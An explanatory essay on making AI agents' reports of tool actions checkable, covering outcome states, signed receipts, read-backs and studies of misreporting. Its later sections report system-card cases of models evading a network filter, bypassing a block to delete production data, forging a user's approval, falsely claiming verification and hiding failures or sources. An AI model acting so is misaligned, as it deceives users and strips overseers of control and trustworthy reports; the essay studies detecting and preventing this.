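| Acknowledged | The payment system has accepted a call, but the ledger shows no completed refund marked R-104 |
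| Unknown | None of the above |

"Confirmed" means that the ledger shows conclusively what the agent's calls did, whether or not the result was right. The report takes its amount from the ledger, so if the agent intends to refund $40 but issues the refund twice, the reported amount is $80.

An action counts as "attempted" only if the system refused every call. If the first call times out and the payment system refuses the second, the first may still have moved the money, so the state is unknown.

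Here are the five states of the world from the original refund example, along with two harder cases.

| What happens | Reply | Ledger | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes no call | None | No refund | Not attempted |
| The payment system rejects the call | Error | No refund | Attempted: "The payment system refused the refund." |
| The payment system accepts the call but never moves the money | "Request accepted" | No refund | Acknowledged: "The payment system accepted the request, but I can't yet see the refund." |
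| The payment system moves the money | "Request accepted" | $40 marked R-104 | Confirmed: "I've refunded your $40." |
| The first reply gets lost, the agent tries again, and the money moves twice | Timeout, then "request accepted" | Two refunds of $40 marked R-104 | Confirmed: "I refunded $80, which is $40 too much." |
| The payment system moves the money, but the ledger takes an hour to update | "Request accepted" | No refund, then $40 marked R-104 | Acknowledged, then confirmed |
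| The call times out, and a colleague refunds the customer by hand | Timeout | $40 without R-104 | Unknown: "A colleague has refunded $40. I can't tell whether my own request will also go through." |

For the first hour, the agent can't tell a delayed refund from one that will never arrive, so "acknowledged" is the right report for both. If the payment system guarantees that accepted refunds appear in the ledger within a day, the agent can treat a refund still missing after that as failed. Without such a guarantee, it may never learn whether the refund failed.

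Wang (2026) argues in *Callability Is Not Operability* that if two situations look the same to an agent but require different actions, better reasoning can't guarantee the right choice. The tool has to provide more evidence or make one action safe in both situations. An idempotent refund makes resending safe, so after a timeout the agent can resend R-104 without knowing whether the first call worked. But it still doesn't know what to tell the customer until it gets an answer. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* reports the same limit from its tests, in which suppressing duplicates "did not make outcomes knowable."

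Acting on a guess can also do harm in the opposite direction. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that tries to pay an invoice, gets no reply, and requests a refund to be safe. If the original payment never went through, the refund gives away money. The paper defines an unknown outcome as one that the agent's software can't establish, although something definite has happened in the world. In a traditional database, the parties to a transaction run a recovery procedure that eventually settles any doubt. Outside tools usually have no such procedure, so an outcome can stay unknown indefinitely.

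### Why a matching ledger does not show who paid

When a colleague refunds the customer by hand, the ledger shows one refund of $40 on order A17, as the agent intended. An agent that checked only the order and the amount would mistake the colleague's refund for its own.

Suppose that 60% of calls that time out still move the money, and that colleagues independently refund 10% of such orders (both numbers are invented). The agent's call times out, and the ledger then shows exactly one refund. The probability that only the agent's call worked is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the probability that only a colleague paid is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The probability that the agent made the refund is therefore 0.54 / 0.58, or about 0.93. If colleagues refunded half of such orders, that probability would be only 0.60. Reading the ledger before the call, as in step 1, doesn't solve this, because a colleague may act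 between the two readings.

A ledger entry marked with a unique identifier, R-104, can show that this agent's request produced the refund if the harness never uses R-104 for another task, nobody else can send a request with it, and the payment system copies it from the request into the entry. A log of which account made each request would also distinguish the agent from its colleagues, but not one of the agent's calls from another.

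Many tools don't support such an identifier. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. The standard's labels for tool behavior can't fully express any of the features needed to rule out duplicated, missing or mistaken effects. A developer would have to add those features to each tool separately.

### Signed tool receipts

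In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) tested a way to catch agents that misreport their tool results. After each call, the harness creates a receipt containing the tool's name, the time, the number of results, some key facts from the output, and short codes computed from the input and the full output. The harness signs the receipt with a key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge one. The model must label each claim in its answer with the receipt that supports it, and a program checks each claim against its receipt.

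Basu took correct answers in four languages and inserted errors into 1,200 of them, leaving 600 unchanged. The table compares the receipts with the best other method, a classifier based on features of the answer.

| Inserted error | Caught with receipts | Caught by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had found something | 91.3% | 60% |
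| A wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% | 71% |
| An inference stated as a fact | 82.3% | 72% |
| A source that the agent never opened | 78.4% | 58% |

The check took about 12 milliseconds per answer and wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers, compared with 10% for the classifier. Asking the model the same question twice and comparing the answers took three to five seconds and caught 45% of the errors.

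Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error appeared equally often and their detection rates average about 87%, so the overall rate should be about 87% too. Even at 91%, many warnings would be false alarms if most reports were true. If 50 of every 1,000 reports were false, the receipts would catch about 45 of them but also flag 38 of the 950 correct reports, so almost half of the warnings would be mistaken. The errors were also artificial, and real ones may be subtler.

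A receipt shows what the tool returned, so it remains valid even if the tool returned something false. If the payment system replies "request accepted" but never moves the money, the shop's agent still has a genuine receipt for that reply. The receipt therefore supports a report of "acknowledged" but not "confirmed".

A receipt's value also depends on who signs it. If a customer suspects the shop of lying about a refund, a receipt signed by the shop's own software won't settle the dispute. *CATP* (2026) describes signed records of permission for an agent's actions, and acknowledges that these records can't independently prove that the computer running the agent was trustworthy. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving the request should sign. For a refund, the most useful receipt would include the payment system's signature, the identifier R-104 and the amount paid.

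### Checking before trying again

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested read-backs on tools that fail partway. In one task, an agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The simulated tools sometimes timed out after doing the work, did only part of it, or took time to show a change.

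After an unclear reply, a program checked whether the intended result was in place and returned true, false or unknown. The agent tried again only if the program returned false. The program checked details such as the invoice's amount, because a half-finished invoice would pass a check that tested only whether an invoice existed.

Each cell of the table shows the result without the check, then with it.

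| Share of calls that time out | Customer task done correctly | Duplicate actions, customer task | Duplicate actions, invoice task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% → 100% | 20% → 0% | 32% → 0% |
| 20% | 84% → 100% | 44% → 16% | 52% → 16% |
| 35% | 64% → 100% | 72% → 20% | 76% → 20% |

The checks helped, but each percentage comes from only 25 runs, and two of the six drops in duplicates are not statistically significant. The comparison also favored the checks, because the other agent had instructions to retry without checking.

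The checks did not eliminate duplicates. If the program checks too early, it may miss a change that has already happened, and the agent will repeat the action. The identifiers should have prevented this, but the software computed them partly from the time of the call, so a retry could get a new identifier. For the same reason, two genuine requests with the same details could share an identifier if they came close together. An identifier that the harness assigns once per task avoids both problems.

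Retrying can fix a real failure, but it can also cause new errors. In a separate experiment on the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried did at least as well as one that checked and retried if necessary. It succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72%, and made fewer duplicates.

The published algorithm also returns "failure" when it runs out of attempts, even if the last check was inconclusive. An agent that passed this on could tell a customer that a refund had failed when the money was already on its way. With a separate state for unknown outcomes, the program could report that neither success nor failure had been confirmed.

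Wang tested whether a read-back also makes the final report more accurate. Some tool replies were deliberately false, indicating success when nothing had changed or failure when the change had gone through. Letting agents check the true state reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points across three models. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious enough to avoid these errors. That caution may not extend to other tasks, since GPT-5.6 models often claimed to have completed reviews they had left unfinished.

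In another test, the reply got lost after the action had taken effect. Tools that recognised repeated requests reduced duplicates by 56.9 points, although GPT-5.6 Sol again gained less than the others. Wang deliberately caused all these failures, so the results show how much each feature helps when a failure occurs, but not how common failures are in practice.

### Tools that misdescribe what they did

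All these checks depend on text that some program wrote. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive whose tools worked correctly but described their results badly. One search for documents from 1920 matched 4,772, fetched the first 20, and reported "Found 20 document(s)", so the agent could not tell that there were more.

Jeffries gave three models the same search results, worded either in the original style or more clearly, and measured how often they made a claim the evidence couldn't support.

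| What the unclear wording left out | Unsupported claims, unclear wording | Unsupported claims, clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the text was not searched | 100% | 8% |
| The list was incomplete | 62% | 0% |
| A page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% |

The clear wording sometimes also included instructions about what not to claim, so the improvement may not come from the added facts alone. Jeffries chose cases where the wording was known to cause trouble, and the agents couldn't make further calls to investigate.

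The unclear wording also misled the models that checked the answers. Jeffries wrote false answers for the first three kinds of case and asked three models whether the tool's output supported them. The models accepted the false answers in all 90 checks with the unclear wording and rejected them in all 90 with the clear wording.

A payment tool could cause the same problem by printing "Refund successful" as soon as it queued a refund. The agent would have a real call, a real result and a valid receipt, but its report could still be false. A better tool would print "Refund R-104 queued, not yet paid". Jeffries found that such misleading wording can be detected with little effort. Coding agents given a short prompt found misleading descriptions in two popular open-source agent systems, and one of the projects accepted a correction before the paper came out.

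Clear wording did little to stop agents from confusing identifiers. Users asked for the number of a page scan, but the output contained only a document number. Agents usually gave the document number as the scan number, even when the output labelled it as a document number. Almost every document number was also a valid scan number for some unrelated item, so the mistake raised no error. An agent could confuse an order number with a refund number in the same way. A program should therefore match R-104 against the ledger and reject any other kind of number in that field.

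### Choosing what makes the comparison

The acting model, a fresh copy of it or a separate program could compare the prediction with the read-back. Each can miss different errors.

| Checker | Main advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The acting model | It already has the whole history of the task | A failure that contradicts its own plan |
| A fresh copy | It hasn't seen the plan | A fact missing from what it receives, or a weakness it shares with the first copy |
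| A separate program | It gives the same answer every time | Anything its programmer didn't tell it to check |

The acting model is the easiest checker to use and probably the least reliable. It may accept a bad result as soon as it arrives. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents gave confident false answers in 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool, usually because they had accepted the tool's output without noticing a problem. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Across 1,920 trials in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), models trained to reason noticed fewer tool faults than ordinary models from the same family.

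A fresh copy of the model can do much better with the same evidence. In Bai and colleagues' study, a judge rejected most of the false claims that agents made about their robot tasks. But the copy needs the right evidence and the right question. Jeffries tested checking models on 46 false answers that agents had written from unclear output, varying what the models received.

| Question | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
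|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | Accepted 96% | Accepted 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | Accepted 98% | Accepted 0% |

A checker given only the tool's reply can't detect what the reply left out. For the refund, the fresh copy should check the ledger to determine whether the customer received the money, instead of comparing the agent's message with the reply.

A separate program suits the refund best because it can compare the order, amount, identifier and status fields exactly. But it will repeat its programmer's mistakes every time, since, as *VReAct* (2026) points out, a check written in code passes any error the code doesn't test for. If the programmer forgot to check the currency, the program would confirm a refund of 40 yen. Checking each action is not always enough either, since the robots in Bai and colleagues' study could complete individual movements and still fail the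 task.

Some questions need the judgement of a model or a person, such as whether a photograph shows that the parcel arrived damaged. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), every model tended to overstate which questions a program could check, and the paper recommends settling this in advance by running the checks. The agent should then report which kind of check it relied on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents state what they checked and where, separately from how confident they are.

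### Training a model to make the comparison

A model could also learn to make the comparison itself. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) discusses animals' efference copies as a guide for future robots. Wu and Xiao's small agents learned to make this kind of comparison from an echo of their messages.

The closest test in a language model is in *Don't Act Blindly* (2026), where Zhang, Xue and colleagues trained a model called VeriGUI to operate phone apps from screenshots. At each step, the model judges whether its last action worked, chooses the next action, and writes a prediction of its effect. At the next step, it is supposed to compare the new screen with that prediction.

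In training, the model earned 1 point for judging correctly whether its last action had worked. It lost 2 points for claiming that a failed action had succeeded, and 0.5 for claiming that a successful one had failed. If p is the probability that the action worked, claiming success earns an average of

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

and claiming failure earns

(1 − p) − 0.5p = 1 − 1.5p.

Claiming success is better only if p is greater than 2/3. With equal penalties, the threshold would be 1/2, so this reward trains the model to be more cautious about claiming success. For payments, a developer could increase the penalty for false claims, which would raise the threshold further.

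After a failed action, the 7-billion-parameter version chose a correct next step 52.5% of the time and the 3-billion-parameter version 51.1%, compared with 45.5% for UI-TARS-7B, another open model. The gain is modest, and it is unclear whether it came from comparing the screen with the model's written expectation. Zhang and colleagues created the failures by showing the old screen again after an action that should have changed it. A model could learn to recognise these failures from the screen and the recorded action, without using its expectation. The training also didn't include failures that changed the screen in the wrong way, such as opening the wrong customer's account.

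The five report states are only a proposal, although the other parts of the design have been tested on artificial failures. A learned comparator that checks the tool calls of a large, general-purpose model is also only a proposal. Researchers could test one by changing only the stored prediction, for example from a $40 refund to a $60 refund, while leaving the action and its result the same. A model that compares the result with its prediction should then report a mismatch. If its answer stays the same, it is judging the result in some other way.

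## How far grounded reports can be trusted

Suppose the shop's agent tells a customer, "I sent one refund request. The $40 has reached your card. I did it because your parcel arrived damaged." The harness's record of calls can support the first sentence and the payment system's ledger can support the second, but neither contains evidence for the third.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | What the evidence leaves open |
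|---|---|---|
| What I commanded | The harness's record of calls | Whether the agent also acted by a route the harness doesn't record |
| What happened | A read-back from the ledger | Whether a later change will reverse it |
| Why I did it | Experiments that change the supposed reason | Whether that reason was at work in this particular case |

### Why feedback does not reach the reason

Different reasons can lead to the same action. The agent might have sent the refund because the parcel was damaged, because the customer was angry, or because it expected a grader to reward refunds. In each case it would have made the same call and the ledger would show the same $40, so nobody can determine the agent's reason from the call record and the ledger, however accurate they are.

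The call record can sometimes count against a stated reason, though. Developers publish system cards with new models to describe their safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model with different safeguards, describes a test that forbade direct internet access. In its visible reasoning, the model described its next step as a check on whether the network was reachable. But its command hid a web address from a filter by breaking it into fragments, which a simple connection check would not require.

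A reason can also include a checkable factual claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an agent that worked around a block to delete rows from a production database. Internal measurements suggested that the model assumed the user had approved the deletion, but the transcript contains no approval. If the agent had said "I deleted them because you approved it", a reader could have checked the transcript and found no approval, but couldn't have learned from it whether the false assumption caused the deletion.

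To find out what caused an action, an experimenter has to change the supposed cause. The shop could run the agent on many copies of the same complaint and replace the photograph with one of an undamaged parcel in half of them. If the agent sent the refund equally often in both halves, the damage would not be the cause. Anthropic researchers did something similar inside a version of Mythos 5. When they suppressed the internal activity associated with being graded, the model less often said that it had followed the user's instructions or drew attention to its own good conduct. Those statements therefore depended partly on an expectation of being graded. Such experiments show what tends to influence an agent, but they don't establish why it sent one particular refund.

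A fluent explanation adds little, since people also explain choices they never made.

### Mistakes, dishonesty and unused evidence

A report is mistaken if it is false and the agent has not registered this. It is dishonest if the agent has registered the truth and words the report to give a different impression. Better feedback should reduce mistakes, but it does not address dishonesty, because a dishonest agent already has the information.

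Mythos 5 made what looks like a plain mistake while monitoring a software release. It reported no errors because it had searched for only one error name, while 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. Opus 5 was more clearly dishonest on a multiple-choice accounting question. Its subtraction gave 3,300, which was not among the options, so it tried to guess the expected answer. In its private reasoning, it noted that one figure would expose the inconsistency and decided to leave it out. It then presented about 3,600 as the result of the subtraction. Anthropic found that fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored misrepresented a computation this seriously.

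Other cases are harder to classify. Mythos 5 once rebuilt a revenue report, ran several checks on the code without running the report itself, and told the user that it had verified the work "end-to-end". When the user ran the report, it failed immediately. The model's context contained the list of checks, so it had the information it needed to describe them accurately. It may have known that its claim was false, or it may never have checked the claim against the list.

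Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found that a model can have the right information and not act on it. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model, navigate a small text maze in which it had to collect a key to open a door. The model could see the whole maze at every step, and the researchers asked it about the maze in separate queries. In three failures that they present as illustrations, the model correctly answered that a direction was blocked but still chose to move that way. This is hard to describe as dishonesty, because a model gains nothing by walking into a wall.

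They also measured the gap across 3,194 moves. From the model's activations they estimated where it took itself to be, and from its choices they estimated how much it valued each position. If g(a) is the value of the position that move a leads to, and E averages over the positions the model might think it is in, the belief-action gap for a chosen move a is

R = max E[g(a′)] − E[g(a)]

where the maximum is over all possible moves a′. If the best move is worth 0.8 on average and the chosen one 0.3, the gap is 0.5. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first.

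These figures are rough. The estimated values predicted 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. The study was also about choosing moves, not describing past ones. But a model writes a report by choosing words, and a failure the model has registered might influence those words as little as the wall influenced the move. So a false report from a model that has the correct information is not enough to prove dishonesty.

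### Three tests and their limits

Comparing the report with the log shows whether the report is false. To find out why it is false, an investigator can ask a copy of the agent a neutral question, such as "Which checks did you run, and what did each return?", and examine the model's internal activity. Ideally, the results would look like this:

| Cause of the false report | Answer to a neutral question | Internal measurements |
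|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Repeats the error | No sign that the model registered the failure |
| Unused evidence | Correct | Signs of the failure, but none of a plan to hide it |
| Dishonesty | Correct, or a repeat of the false claim | Signs of the failure and of a plan to hide it |

Anthropic tested Claude models on problems whose answers could easily leak to them, then asked directly whether they had seen a leaked answer. Models that had seen one admitted it in the vast majority of cases. So when a leak was missing from the first report, the model usually had the information to report it. But a question can prompt a model to look back and notice something it had overlooked, so a correct answer shows only that the evidence was available, not that the model had used it when it wrote the report.

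In the same test, telling the models that using leaked information was "cheating" made them less likely to mention it in their final explanations. Anthropic concludes that models are less honest about actions that carry this label. That may be right, but the results cover every run in which a model saw a leak, including any runs in which the model ignored the leaked answer after the warning, solved the problem itself and so had less to mention.

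A model's written reasoning can reveal more than its answers. On a puzzle about folding a cube, Opus 5 wrote in its reasoning that it would go with B without a clearer picture. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the edges, but its reasoning contains no such analysis.

But written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model decides. Okcu and colleagues repeatedly interrupted their model's reasoning to see which move it would make at each point. In 753 decisions where the text announced a choice, the model's preference had almost always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens. Reasons written after the preference settled may be justifications for a choice already made. The text does affect the decision, however, because inserting reasoning from a different decision changed the model's move.

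Internal measurements have a similar weakness. Anthropic uses a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short descriptions. In one case, Mythos 5 described a missing image in detail, while the tool's output repeatedly described the model as fabricating. This suggests that the model had registered that there was no image. But Anthropic warns that the tool's descriptions can contain invented details, and that they may show only an association. Okcu and colleagues could read facts about the maze from their model's activations, yet the edits they tried gave them little control over its moves. A model doesn't necessarily use the information that researchers can extract from it.

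### What Anthropic measures

The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a test of honest summaries of coding work. It works as follows:

1. Anthropic takes a record of a coding task with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, missing features or design decisions that nobody approved.
2. It places the record in the model's context as if the model had done the work.
3. It asks for a status report or a description of the code change. Some requests are neutral, and others start by praising the work.
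4. It counts a summary as dishonest if the model does not volunteer the failures.

Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8 and much better than every other Claude model compared. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commentary on the card, gives rates of 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

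This is a large improvement, but the test differs from everyday work, so the 4.6% doesn't measure how often Fable 5's everyday summaries are dishonest. Anthropic chose records in which the original model had misled the user, which makes the test harder than ordinary work. The test is easier in other ways. The records are shorter than those of similar failures in real use, and a model that always reported problems would get a perfect score, as it would on the benchmarks in which every tool had failed. The work also came from another model, and a model may report another's failures more easily than it notices its own. Anthropic expects models to rank in the same order in real use.

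The measure's name also implies more than its design supports. A model that overlooks a failing test gets the same mark as one that hides it, so the rate combines mistakes, failures to use evidence, and dishonesty.

Two other measures in the card concern what the model did. In the first, Anthropic used 500 prompts that called for a tool the model did not have, such as one for running code. Mythos 5 avoided pretending to have used the tool in 87% of cases, compared with 95% for Opus 4.8. The prompts were deliberately difficult, as Anthropic had picked ones that an older model failed. In the second, Anthropic had another Claude model search 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 by Anthropic staff. It found 16, or about 1.8%, in which Mythos 5 reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. The search was for clear problems, so it probably missed subtler ones.

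The honesty sections of the next cards do not repeat the coding-summary test, but Anthropic did score Opus 5 for false claims of completion in about 3,200 simulated sessions, with another model as judge. Opus 5 misled users about as often as recent models or less often, and improved greatly at disclosing its own bad or lazy work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the newer model falsely claims to have finished a task less often than its predecessors. These scores depend on the mix of scenarios, so they are useful for comparing models but not for predicting rates in a customer's own work.

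A model may also report more carefully when it suspects a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that 43% of the simulated sessions with Mythos 5.2 scored high for this suspicion, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A high score is supposed to mean that the suspicion affected a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Until developers measure that, good scores on simulated tasks are only moderate evidence about reports to real users.

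### What a verified report can still hide

The main benefit of grounding is that other people can check the report. It also makes a false report easier to diagnose. If the harness has put a failed read-back in the context and the agent still reports success, missing feedback did not cause the error.

Checking the claims in a report does not reveal what the agent left out. In one of Anthropic's transcripts, Mythos 5 found a finished solution in a project's history, used it, and presented the result without mentioning where it came from. No rule forbade this, and signed receipts for every claim in the report would not have revealed the source. Even when explicitly instructed to report leaked answers, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about a quarter of the runs in which it saw one.

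Training could make agents more likely to leave out their failures. Suppose an agent carries out ten steps and three fail. If it reports only the seven successes, every claim is true, and a developer who penalises only false claims won't penalise the report. The harness can partly prevent this by listing every failed check and every action that changed something, whether or not the agent mentions them, but someone still has to decide which items on a long list matter.

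Grounding can also make an agent's explanations seem more trustworthy than they are. A customer who sees that the refund arrived may be more likely to believe the stated reason for it. But if the harness writes the sentence about the refund, the accuracy of that sentence is no evidence of the model's honesty. Even if the model writes it, the model may report amounts more accurately than reasons, because the ledger would expose only errors in the amounts. Putting the reason under a separate heading, such as "The agent's explanation (not checked)", would help.

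### When to use the log

Readers should use the log and the read-back to check whether the agent made a call, how much money moved, or whether a test ran. This matters most when money is at stake, when someone disputes what happened, or when the next step is hard to undo. In one of Anthropic's examples, Mythos 5 reported that two stored passwords could conflict and that the system's choice between them was "indeterminate". When the user asked for proof, it turned out that the model had opened a test session and done nothing in it, so the empty session was better evidence of what the model had tested than its report was.

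However, a log is only as reliable as its sources. Anthropic describes a case in which Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion and got past the check by supplying a quotation that the user had never written. A log that stored this quotation as an approval would be wrong. The solution, as with the tool markers that Cavale's model learned to imitate, is to take the approval from a channel that the model can't write to.

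The report is still useful because a log doesn't show what the actions were for. A ledger entry of $40 doesn't show whether the agent meant to refund the whole price or half of it. In a report, the agent can state its aim, point out the two or three entries that matter among thousands, and mention doubts that led to no action. These statements may be wrong, but a reader can use them to decide what to check.

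The stated reason can be useful even if nobody can establish that it caused the action. If the agent writes that the shop's policy covers parcels that arrive damaged, a manager can read the policy, look at the photograph and decide whether the refund was justified, regardless of why the agent sent it. The cause matters more when the shop wants to predict what the agent will do with the next customer. To do that, the shop needs experiments or a long record of the agent's decisions.
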